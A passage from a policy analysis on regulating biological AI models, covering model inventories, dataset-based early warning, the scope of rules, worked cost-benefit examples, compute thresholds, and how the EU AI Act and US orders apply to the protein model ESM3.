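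They did not do the same for the many ordinary models where the LLM found no safeguard, so any safeguards it missed would make the true share somewhat higher than 3.2%. The survey also left out papers the team would have had to buy individually, and it offers little information about drug companies' private models. These gaps are unlikely to raise the share to 30%.

A low figure is not alarming in itself, because protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database, and a model that helps chemists improve a heart drug may need no biosecurity safeguard. The share of models with safeguards among those with a capability of concern would be more useful. Combining data from Epoch AI and the Global Risk Index could provide that figure, since Epoch AI adapted its categories and some of its search terms from the index. Both withhold the necessary details from the public,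 but Epoch AI shares its safeguard data with people who have a legitimate interest, and a government would presumably qualify.

### Datasets as an early sign

An inventory records existing models. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 National Academies report, proposed also looking at the data that future models will need. Because data seems to be the main limit on biological AI models, a new high-quality dataset may show which ability these models will gain next.

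*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post from the University of Virginia, reproduces the recommendation that the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) develop an "if-then" strategy to continuously evaluate both data and AI capabilities. If a certain dataset appeared, officials would watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appeared, they would watch for signs of dangerous use.

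One of the Academies' examples starts with large collections of viral sequences. On their own, these show how viruses are related. If someone links them to good records of how each virus spread among people, a model could learn which genetic differences go with faster spread. Officials would then check whether anyone had built such a model. If a model could infer from a virus's sequence how it spreads, they would look for attempts to modify existing pathogens. The new dataset would not trigger a ban at any stage, so public health agencies could keep using it to track outbreaks.

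This has practical advantages because there are far fewer major datasets than models, the datasets take years and a lot of money to assemble, and the people who run them usually know who has asked for access.

The main scientific doubt is whether dangerous abilities come only from obviously dangerous data. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, points out that living things share ancestry, so a model trained on one group of organisms may learn something that applies to another. If this happens often, a government that monitored only data on human viruses could miss dangerous models. Automated laboratories might also produce a valuable dataset quickly and privately.

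The triggers need precise wording. Under one of the Academies' conditions, officials should assess the risk of bioweapons if a model could "predictably generate" a new virus capable of replicating. Six months later, Evo models designed bacteriophages. Most of the designs failed and the rest infect only bacteria, so officials could disagree about whether the models met the condition. It would have been better to specify in advance what success rate counted and for which kinds of virus.

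### Who should keep the list, and how often?

So far, nonprofits have done most of the published tracking. RAND is turning the Global Risk Index into its Risk Index Observatory, which it will update continuously with the help of automated searches. A language model will do the first screening, and experts will review the models that look important. RAND plans to publish summaries but share detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It is also developing a calculator to help developers estimate their own model's risk and find suitable safeguards.

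These groups can move quickly and work across borders, but they depend on grants. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, for example, paid for both of Epoch AI's surveys. They also cannot require developers to answer questions, and they cannot combine their lists with classified intelligence. A sensible division of labour would leave the broad inventory to groups like these, under contracts long enough to keep it going, while bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI tested the few highest-ranked models. No country could do all this work alone, because the 57 models in the index came from 24 countries.

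Any list of models goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the researchers studied them. If Epoch AI's survey runs to early 2026, its 1,196 models appeared at a rate of roughly 70 a month, so an annual list would be missing more than 800 by the next edition.

Few of those would need a close look. The Global Risk Index judged that about a third of its models might have frontier capabilities and fully assessed 5% of the total. At the same proportions, officials would sift around 23 new models a month and study three or four in depth, which a small team could easily do.

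Unpublished models are harder to track. If LLM agents can rebuild biological AI models, as UK AISI's ReproBAIT tests suggest, the copies would not appear in any inventory. But the person rebuilding a model would usually still need suitable training data, and the organisation that holds the data might notice the request.

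## How wide could the rules reach, and what does each choice trade away?

Officials can use an inventory to see which models exist, but they need a law to impose duties on developers, and that law has to specify which developers it covers. The American and European laws described so far mostly apply to companies that build the largest general-purpose models. Legislators could narrow that scope, or widen it in steps until it covered every AI model that scientists build.

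The table sets out five possible scopes. Each includes the models in the rows above it.

| Scope | Who has duties | Main risk it misses | Who bears a needless burden | How a developer could stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named LLMs | The few companies on an official list | New LLMs and all biological AI models | Almost nobody | Release a new model before officials update the list |
| All frontier models | The small number of companies that build them | Biological AI models, and smaller LLMs adapted for biology | Companies whose frontier models are weak at biology | Keep the model just below the limit, or adapt someone else's |
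| Frontier models and large biological AI models | Those companies and some well-funded biology groups | Small biological AI models with dangerous abilities | Groups that build large models for harmless tasks | Train a smaller, more specialised model |
| All biological AI models | Hundreds of university groups and companies | Models from other fields that turn out to be useful for misuse | Most of the groups covered | Present the model as chemistry or general science, or move abroad |
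| All scientific AI | Anyone who trains a model for research, including astronomers and climate scientists | Little on paper, but officials could overlook a dangerous model among so many | Nearly everyone covered | Move abroad, or ignore the rule and hope that nobody notices |

A list of named models is clear, but it leaves out any model it doesn't name. The June export controls, which in effect listed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A rule for all frontier models avoids this gap because it covers each new one as soon as a company builds it.

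Size is a reasonable way to define that class for LLMs, but it works badly in biology. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million to train, with RoseTTAFold, a popular open model that predicts protein structures. RoseTTAFold's developers trained it for four weeks on eight chips, which would have cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices of the time. A size limit high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would also exempt a model like RoseTTAFold.

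Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024), in *AI and biosecurity*, proposed a scope close to the table's third row, with an important addition. Officials would evaluate a biological AI model before release if its developers had trained it with a very large amount of compute on a great deal of biological data. They would also evaluate a model trained with less compute on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data linking viruses' genes to their ability to spread in a pandemic. The paper gives 10^26 FLOP as an example of "very large". That is about a hundred times the compute of the largest biology training run in Epoch AI's database, so for now the sensitive-data test would identify nearly all the models that officials evaluate.

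Large biological AI models are also easier for one government to reach. Bloomfield and colleagues checked author locations in 59 publications on such models and found that 18 of the 20 models that used the most compute had at least one author in the United States. The much broader Global Risk Index found biological AI models from 76 countries, so a national rule for all of them would not reach many developers.

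A broad rule would also cover many models that seem to pose little risk. GovAI considers the risk from most biological AI models limited. The Frontier Model Forum does not include many defensive and analytic models, such as those used for quality control, among its main concerns. Chan and colleagues put data analysis in their lowest risk tier, though they offer the tiers as a rough guide and have not validated them as a score. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an American engineering biology consortium, calls for proportionate rules because these models could greatly benefit vaccines, crops and medicine.

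Bloomfield and colleagues thought that trying to control a "vast swath of AI research" would probably do more harm than good. One problem is that a rule covering very different models has to be vague. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that rules for general-purpose AI tend to be broad but shallow, because the models' uses have so little in common that legislators rely instead on technical features such as size. A law that covered both a galaxy classifier and a protein designer would have the same problem.

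Wang and colleagues would rather regulate how people use AI. That suits hiring software, where the employer is known and an unfair decision can be appealed. It works less well against biological weapons, because attackers hide what they are doing and already face criminal penalties. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) proposes that legislators define a law's scope by the specific risks they want to reduce, which is a more useful starting point. All five scopes in the table use the type of model as a rough proxy for those risks.

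### Loopholes in narrow rules

In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose introduced a 2023 study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on how AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. They wanted more precise risk assessments because people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), the study also warned that developers may deliberately exploit loopholes if regulators limit oversight to a small set of models.

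A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training compute gives developers a reason to stay below that limit. Suppose complying would cost a company $500,000 and take several weeks. The company could stop training at 95% of the limit and probably lose very little performance. A biology group could split one broad model into two specialised ones, each below the limit. Neither developer would break the law, and the models might be just as dangerous.

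A model can also go unregulated even when no one is trying to avoid the rules. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU's AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, a large protein model, mainly because official guidelines tie generality to human language.

More developers would exploit a loophole if they gained more from it. Few academic biologists would redesign a model to avoid a one-page form, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that academics are under pressure to publish quickly, so more might do it to avoid a six-month delay. Rules that impose heavier duties therefore need tighter drafting.

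A wider scope also gives more developers a reason to move to countries with weaker rules, a risk that Moulange and colleagues warn about. Legislators can keep the scope narrow and still close some loopholes, for example by counting related models as one or letting the regulator add a model that was plainly built to stay under the limit. Bloomfield and colleagues want regulators to have limited flexibility of this sort.

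### A worked example

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a country has 1,000 AI models, 10 of which are dangerous. Let c be the burden of covering one model, including the developer's time, the regulator's time and any useful research that the rule delays. Let H be the harm that the rule averts, on average, by covering one dangerous model. H equals the chance that the model would contribute to an attack or accident, multiplied by the damage and by the share of that damage the rule would prevent.

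| Group | Models | Dangerous models | Cost of covering the group | Harm averted | Covering it pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 20 | 4 | 20c | 4H | H is more than 5c |
| Large biological AI models | 10 | 2 | 10c | 2H | H is more than 5c |
| Smaller biological AI models | 270 | 4 | 270c | 4H | H is more than 67.5c |
| Other scientific models | 700 | 0 | 700c | 0 | Never |

The last column divides each group's cost by its number of dangerous models. Large biological AI models are as good a target as frontier models, because one in five is dangerous in both groups. The smaller biological AI models include as many dangerous models as the frontier group, but officials would have to cover 270 models to reach them. Covering the other scientific models adds cost without reaching any dangerous ones. If one of those 700 were dangerous, covering them all would be worthwhile only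 if H were more than 700c.

It matters that the table takes the groups one at a time, because a combined total can hide a loss on one group. Suppose H is 40c. Covering all 300 frontier and biological AI models would cost 300c and avert harm worth 400c, for a net gain of 100c. Covering only the 30 large ones would cost 30c and avert 240c, for a net gain of 210c. The wide rule gains less because covering the 270 small models would cost 270c and avert only 160c.

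### A short form before a full review

Officials could ask the developers of all 300 frontier and biological AI models in scope to fill in a short form, then fully review only the models whose forms raise concern. Suppose each form costs 0.02c, or $1,000 if a full review costs $50,000. The 300 forms would cost 6c. If officials then reviewed 30 models, the total would be 36c, compared with 300c for reviewing them all. If those 30 included 9 of the 10 dangerous models, the rule would miss one.

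The next table gives the net benefit of each rule, meaning the harm averted minus the cost, for three values of H.

| Rule | Cost | Dangerous models covered | H = 10c | H = 40c | H = 400c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review frontier models | 20c | 4 | 20c | 140c | 1,580c |
| Review frontier and large biological AI models | 30c | 6 | 30c | 210c | 2,370c |
| Form for 300 models, then review 30 | 36c | 9 | 54c | 324c | 3,564c |
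| Review all 300 | 300c | 10 | −200c | 100c | 3,700c |
| Review all 1,000 | 1,000c | 10 | −900c | −600c | 3,000c |

The two-step rule does best at the two lower values of H. Reviewing all 300 models costs 264c more and covers one additional dangerous model, so it is better only when H is above 264c.

A form also makes it cheaper to check models outside biology. Suppose one of the 700 other scientific models is dangerous, and the form is as accurate for them as it is for the first 300. The forms would cost 14c, and officials would review about 51 models, nearly all of them harmless. Allowing for the one-in-ten chance that the form misses the dangerous model, checking these models would be worthwhile if H were more than about 73c, compared with 700c without the form.

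RAND plans similar automated screening for its Risk Index Observatory, but that screening will rely on technical descriptions of the models. The form relies on answers from developers, who might not realise that a model has a dangerous ability or might give a false answer to avoid the review. Officials could discourage false answers by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen models. Ten such reviews would add 10c to the cost and have only about a 4% chance of finding the one missed model, so they would be useful mostly as a deterrent.

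The form also has to be reliable. If it led officials to only 6 of the 10 dangerous models, they would do better to drop it and review the 30 largest models, because that review would also find 6 dangerous models and would cost 6c less.

### What the answer depends on

Nobody knows how many real models are dangerous, but the Global Risk Index gives some idea of the range. Its 13 Red models are about 1% of the 1,131 it found. If the 367 possible frontier models deserved a Red rating as often as the 57 hand-picked ones did, which may well be too high a rate, there would be about 84, or 7% of the total. Among the example's 270 smaller biological AI models, 1% would mean about 3 dangerous ones and 7% about 20. Covering the group would be worthwhile if H were more than 90c in the first case, or more than 13.5c in the second.

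The assumption that none of the 700 is dangerous is also doubtful. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, cite a chemistry model that researchers easily redirected towards toxic molecules, which shows that a model built for a harmless purpose can still be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues expected that regulators might one day need to evaluate models that can run laboratory experiments on their own, even those not trained on biological data.

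H is even harder to estimate. If Peppin and colleagues' sceptical case is right, H is small, but Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that companies' safety assessments underestimate the danger. Later trials have not settled the question because they measured help with particular tasks, while H also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how bad the worst attacks would be.

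Those worst attacks could dominate the estimate. O'Prey and Teran's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* describes a 2025 exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with AI's help. In the scenario, the pandemic killed 60 million people. If covering a model reduced the probability of such an outbreak by even one in a million, it would save 60 lives on average.

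The same is true in dollar terms. If c is $100,000, covering the smaller biological AI models pays when H is above $6.75 million. An outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage would justify this if covering each dangerous model reduced the probability of the outbreak by about one in 150,000. No trial or expert panel can measure a probability that small. A sceptic could reasonably put the figure at one in ten million, in which case the rule would cost more than it saved. The possibility of catastrophe therefore cannot settle the scope by itself, since a large enough imagined disaster would justify covering almost anything.

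The cost of covering a model will also vary among developers. A university group without compliance staff might find the same paperwork much more disruptive than a large company would. If covering each smaller model cost 3c, covering that group would be worthwhile only if H were above 202.5c. Lu and Lewis suggest that governments provide central testing to reduce the work for developers. They also object that policies built around risk tend to neglect the benefits of biological AI. The example can account for those benefits only if officials count delayed medicines in c as seriously as they count outbreaks in H. Harvard's Belfer Center treats both excessive and weak rules as threats to national security, since excessive rules could slow American biomedicine and weak ones could permit a catastrophe.

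The example also simplifies by adding up H model by model, as if each dangerous model created a separate danger. In reality, several might do much the same thing. If four did, an attacker who lost access to three would use the fourth, so covering three would achieve little. The one dangerous model that the two-step rule misses could then undo much of the benefit of covering the other nine.

H also depends on what the law requires developers to do. Requiring them to file a report averts less harm than controlling who can use the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends different levels of access for models at different levels of risk, which would keep c low for harmless models even under a wide scope. Without such tiers, a regulator with a fixed staff would do worse as the scope grew. If a staff large enough to review 30 models properly had to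 review 300, each model would get a tenth of the attention, and reviewers could easily miss dangerous capabilities.

### When a release cannot be undone

The example treats covering a model as a single decision, but officials also have to decide when to act. Waiting for better evidence is often sensible. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues thought that nobody yet understood the risks of biological AI models well enough to set the right scope for regulation. They recommended starting with regular risk assessments, research on safeguards and voluntary guidelines.

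Waiting is riskier when developers publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Evo's developers had kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Bloomfield and colleagues report that other scientists trained the model on a harmless family of these viruses within weeks of its release. Additional training usually costs much less than building a new model, so leaving out data may not be an effective safeguard for long.

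A second invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a review before release would cost c and avert the full harm H if the model turned out to be dangerous. If the model is open-weight, officials can do nothing after release, so the early review is worth 5% of H on average and is worthwhile if H is more than 20c. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, officials could shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Say this would still avert 80% of the harm. The early review then averts only the remaining 20%, which is worth 1% of H on average, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 100c. With the same 5% chance of danger, the harm needed to justify an early review is therefore one-fifth as large for an open-weight model as for one kept on the developer's servers.

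This is a reason to define the rules' scope by method of release as well as by size and subject. It is a weaker reason to stop a release. If a similar model is already public, holding back another protects almost nobody. If a competitor would publish one within months, the review only delays access, though officials could use the delay to prepare.

Rules can also be hard to undo. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, recounts how experts warned that LLMs would make bioterrorism easy and then changed their minds, and it draws from this a lesson about premature regulation. Newer evidence shows novices gaining a great deal from LLMs on computer tasks, so the experts' change of mind may itself have been premature. Its warning against premature regulation is still fair, because a regulator set up during a scare may outlive the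 reason for it, and patients who die waiting for a delayed treatment are an irreversible loss too.

Irreversibility is therefore the best argument for a short review before open release, with a deadline and a presumption that the developer may publish. Bloomfield and colleagues favour the same presumption towards openness. If the review finds nothing, it will have delayed research by a few weeks. Legislators could also give the law an expiry date, so that they would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing it.

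Even a modest system takes time to build. NTI's *Risky Business* warns that relying on compute alone could bring safeguards in too late, and slow legislation could do the same. If biological AI models keep appearing at about 70 a month, a law that took 18 months to come into effect would miss about 1,260 of them. Based on the share in Epoch AI's database, roughly 290 of those would have published weights. Most would probably be harmless, but officials could not withdraw the few that were dangerous.

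## What do compute thresholds and legal definitions catch and miss?

Laws on frontier models mostly identify them by training compute. One reason is that a developer can estimate compute before there is a model to test, because it has to reserve computer chips before a large training run. Another, given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), is that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single number. Compute has also been a fair guide to the ability of LLMs. Moulange and colleagues cite research showing that models trained with more compute tend to perform better and sometimes gain new abilities.

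The European Commission still calls compute an imperfect proxy. It is much less reliable in biology, and the legal definitions based on it were written with chatbots in mind.

### Counting the calculations

For most LLMs, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are small pieces of the training data, such as parts of words or single amino acids in a protein. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction.

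One of the Commission's examples is an LLM with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP (6 × 600 million × 36 trillion). Another LLM on the list has 3.8 billion parameters, about six times as many, but used less compute, about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours. If the chips ran at half their top speed of 300 trillion calculations per second, the total is again about 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a model reported at 8 × 10^22 FLOP might have used slightly more than 10^23.

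### The American threshold for biology

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report very large models to the Commerce Department, along with their safety test results. The threshold was generally 10^26 operations, but it was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were interim, and the department could replace them.

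The lower figure accounted for biological AI models being smaller than frontier LLMs, and NTI called the order a step in the right direction. But the word "mainly" left a gap. A developer could mix in enough ordinary text to bring biological sequences below half of the data, then argue that the 10^26 threshold applied.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and his 2026 order on frontier models did not restore the biological threshold. California's SB 53 also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations but has no lower one for biology, so it covers none of the biological AI models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate.

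### How much compute did ESM3 use?

The protein model ESM3 is a useful test of these rules because its three sizes fall on different sides of the thresholds. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it fills in the rest. Its developer, the American company EvolutionaryScale, wrote in its paper *ESM3* that it believed nobody had used more compute to train a biological model.

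Sources disagree about which ESM3 model used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues attribute that figure to the smallest model, which anyone can download, but *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) gives it for ESM3 "at its largest scale". The technical supplement to the paper's journal version (Hayes, 2025) resolves the disagreement by listing each model separately.

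| Version | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1.4 billion | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | Anyone can download it |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | Users connect through the developer |
| Large | 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Users connect through the developer |

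The formula agrees with the table. For the open version, 6 × 1.4 billion × 320 billion is about 2.7 × 10^21. Using the 771 billion tokens in ESM3's dataset instead would give about 6.5 × 10^21, which is too high because the open version finished training before it had processed that many tokens. For the large version, using the dataset size would give too low a figure because that model processed some of the data more than once.

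The large version would have been about ten times over the biological threshold in Biden's order, and the other two would have been under it. EvolutionaryScale runs the large version itself, with safety filters, so it can still control that model. The order would not have covered the smaller version that the company had given away.

### Does a protein count as language?

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not explain how to measure either quality, so the Commission's guidelines treat a model as likely to qualify if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

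The Commission based the threshold on seven LLMs and one image generator, each with roughly a billion parameters, and on no biological models. Its draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the smaller models it had looked at came from non-commercial researchers and did not represent what the Act should cover.

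ESM3's large version easily passes the compute test. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that it passes the language test too. The guidelines don't require the language to be human, and they mention "natural language" only in an example. ESM3 processes and generates strings of amino acids, whose order carries meaning somewhat as word order does. Hopkins would like the EU's AI Office to simply confirm that biological languages count. The guidelines also treat computer code as text, which helps this argument a little because code isn't a spoken language.

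Qureshi and colleagues want ESM3 regulated as well, but do not think the current wording allows it. The Commission says it chose language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. That reasoning is hard to apply to anything except human language. The guidelines exclude a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems, even at 10^24 FLOP. They also exclude a model that can do little except write songs, even in English, so one that generates only proteins would hardly qualify.

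This second reading seems more natural, although Qureshi and colleagues overstate the point when they write that ESM3 takes in no human language. Users can describe a protein's function with keywords, and Hayes reports a vocabulary of 68,103 words and short phrases. ESM3 can also return such keywords, but users cannot hold a conversation with it.

Even if Hopkins won the argument about language, the open version of ESM3 would remain outside the indicator because it used only about one thirty-seventh of the required compute.

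### Could ESM3 be general-purpose without language?

A model that fails the indicator can still count as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it is general enough and does a wide range of tasks well. This exception requires neither language nor a minimum amount of compute, so in principle it could cover all three versions of ESM3. A model can also meet the indicator and not count as general-purpose. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not count even if it used 10^24 FLOP.

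There is a reasonable case that ESM3 counts as general. It can predict a protein's structure, propose sequences that would fold into a given shape, label a protein's function and design new proteins. Under recital 98, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters and learned by self-supervision, which means predicting hidden parts of its own training data. Before it issued the guidelines, the European Commission had also explained on a questions-and-answers page that a model could be general even if it handled only one type of data or was especially good at tasks in one domain.

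However, all those tasks concern proteins, and the next recital's examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video. The Act does not settle whether a wide range of tasks within one science is enough.

Hopkins adds that biological AI models work well in combination, because one model's output, such as a viral genome, can be another's input. That is a good reason to worry about them, but it is only weak support for calling each one general-purpose. Almost every model in biology produces something that another can use, so the argument would cover nearly all of them. The exception as a whole has the same problem, since it would stop being exceptional if the Commission applied it to every capable biological AI model.

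### From general-purpose to systemic risk

Classifying ESM3 as general-purpose would not by itself require anyone to test it for biological dangers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists basic duties concerning documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and developers of free, open-source models can skip most of the documentation. Developers have to assess and reduce dangers only if their model also has "systemic risk".

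The Act presumes systemic risk when a general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The large version of ESM3 used about a ninth of that. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model is less capable than the presumption implies, but it cannot use its safeguards to rebut the presumption. The European Commission considers that a well-protected model still carries the risk its safeguards are meant to reduce.

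The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must conclude, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the annex names biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider. Legislators evidently expected that some biological models might qualify. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its own guidelines exclude most biological AI models from that category.

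It is also unclear which models ESM3 would have to match. ESM3 was one of the leading protein models when it came out, but it can do very little compared with the best LLMs.

The Act also gives companies until August 2, 2027 to comply for general-purpose models they put on the market before August 2, 2025. ESM3 dates from 2024, so EvolutionaryScale might have until the 2027 deadline even if the Commission reversed its position now.

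### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its duties for general-purpose models begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the user pays.

Hopkins concludes that ESM3's large version falls outside the exemption, which seems right because a company offers it to customers. The open version is harder to classify. Academics can use it for free, and some ESM3 licences forbid commercial use. But a company can give a model away and still be doing business, for instance by attracting customers to the larger versions.

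For biology as a whole, the research exemption may matter more than any compute threshold. Universities build most biological AI models, and a university that published a model purely for research could probably stay outside the Act however much compute it had used. The exemption depends on why the developer made the model, even though the danger comes from what the model can do and who can get it. An attacker can download a research model as easily as a commercial one.

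Hopkins cites the exemption to reassure critics who fear that covering biological AI models would stifle research. But the exemption is reassuring only because it leaves out many of the models that Hopkins is worried about.

### Four possible repairs

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine.

| Remedy | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Designate ESM3 now | The Commission reads "generality" broadly and then uses its power to designate | It covers one model at a time |
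| Revise the guidelines | The Commission drops the language test or accepts generality within one science | The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the Act differently |
| Amend the Act | Legislators let the Commission designate a model that is not general-purpose | It would take a long time |
| Use other laws | The EU adds biological AI models to its export controls or includes them in its proposed Biotech Act | Export controls do nothing about misuse inside the EU, and the Biotech Act would need new provisions |

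They regard designation as the easiest short-term step and want revised guidelines to accompany it. Hopkins objects to deciding case by case, because the AI Office might treat similar models differently and would never examine a model that nobody brought to its attention. With clear guidelines, a developer would also know whether its model qualified for designation before publishing the weights.

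The amendment would be the most dependable fix because it would let the Commission apply the criteria that already mention biological sequences, without first arguing about whether proteins are a language. But it would still leave out many university models unless legislators also narrowed the research exemption.

Moulange and colleagues found that the US Commerce Department's export controls exempt most software already posted publicly online. A European export control with the same exemption would miss the open version of ESM3.

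The Commission does not appear to have publicly answered either Hopkins or Qureshi and colleagues. In August, its Joint Research Centre published *Biological AI models* (2026), a study of 480 models that identifies policy considerations for the EU. The study may inform a future decision, but it does not change how the Commission interprets the Act.

The Commission's other plans seem unlikely to improve oversight of biological models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and put aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, which mention biological sequences. Even a much lower threshold for systemic risk would not cover a model that the Commission does not consider general-purpose.

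### Why small models can be capable

Compute measures how much training a model received, but not what data it was trained on. For example, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses from the training set of the open version of ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents. Hayes compared this version with a model trained with the same amount of compute but without these removals. The two did about equally well on most tests, but the open version was substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, a difference that a compute threshold would miss.

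A model also needs less compute if it has less to learn. NTI explains that biological AI models have narrower uses and training data than a frontier LLM, which must handle law, poetry and computer code as well as biology.

Good design can also make up for a smaller training run. AlphaFold 2 came out three years before ESM3 and used less compute than ESM3's large version, if EvolutionaryScale was right that the large version set a compute record. Yet on one standard test of protein structure prediction, AlphaFold 2 scored 0.857 out of 1 and the large ESM3 scored 0.724.

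Within the ESM3 family, though, larger models did better. Hayes reports a test in which models had to design proteins that hold particular atoms in the right positions. After some extra training for this kind of task, the small model solved 19% of the problems, the medium model 37% and the large model 66%. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to rank models that share a design and a dataset, but it works much less well across families. RFdiffusion, an earlier model built specifically for protein design, solved 48% of the same problems, more than the medium ESM3.

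Without the extra training, the large version solved only 27%. Developers can often make this kind of improvement with little additional compute, so a model's abilities may change substantially while its official compute total barely rises.

According to the European Commission, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for it under the EU's AI Act only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an LLM trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. Another company could therefore train that LLM on proteins with three times the compute used for the large ESM3 without becoming responsible for the model under the Act.

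Compute thresholds can also miss models trained by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model can gain abilities that took a lot of compute to create while its own count stays low.

### Would a lower threshold help?

A lower threshold would catch more biological AI models, but it would have to be very low to catch some important ones. Moulange and colleagues estimate that RoseTTAFold, the structure-prediction model that cost about $10,000 to train, used at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The table shows which models each threshold would catch. The last column estimates the cost of a training run exactly at each threshold, based on RoseTTAFold's cost per calculation at 2023 prices.

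| Threshold (FLOP) | ESM3 large | ESM3 medium | ESM3 open | RoseTTAFold | Approximate cost of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | $2.7 million |
| 10^22 | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | $270,000 |
| 10^21 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed | $27,000 |
| 10^20 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | $2,700 |

With a threshold of 10^23 operations, the rule applies mainly to companies and well-funded institutes. Lowering the threshold to 10^20 would extend it to almost any laboratory that trains its own model, and newer chips have made such runs even cheaper.

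If the lower threshold applied to all AI models, it would quickly cover too many to manage. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a 2025 Epoch AI count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Biden's order avoided this problem by lowering the threshold only for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But it treated all such sequences alike, so a model trained on wheat genomes would have faced the same threshold as one trained on viral genomes.

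Officials would do better to combine a low compute threshold with a question about data. NTI recommends considering the amount and kind of data that go into a biological AI model, an approach similar to the sensitive-data test that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed. For example, a developer that trained a model with more than 10^21 FLOP might have to state whether the training data covered viruses that infect people or animals. Most groups could answer in a minute, and only those that answered yes would have to do more.

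That question would have distinguished the open ESM3 from the otherwise similar model trained with virus data. It would not reveal whether someone later trained the open version on the excluded virus data, so a regulator would have to test what the modified model could do.

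## What would broad rules cost biological research?

A group can answer one question about its training data in a minute. Testing a model, waiting for permission to publish it or keeping its weights private could be far more burdensome. The worked example called that burden c but gave no value for it. Much of the burden would fall on universities, which build most biological AI models, and on charities and small firms in dozens of countries.

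No country appears to have required biological AI models to be reviewed before release, so there is little direct evidence of how much this would hinder research. The best indirect evidence comes from biologists' experience with LLM safeguards and with the American rules for laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens.

### What research could lose

Over 40 years, scientists added about 230,000 experimentally determined protein structures to the main public archive. According to EBRC, about a million predicted structures are now also available. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, a pioneer of protein design. Biological AI models have also sped up the design of antibodies and antivenoms.

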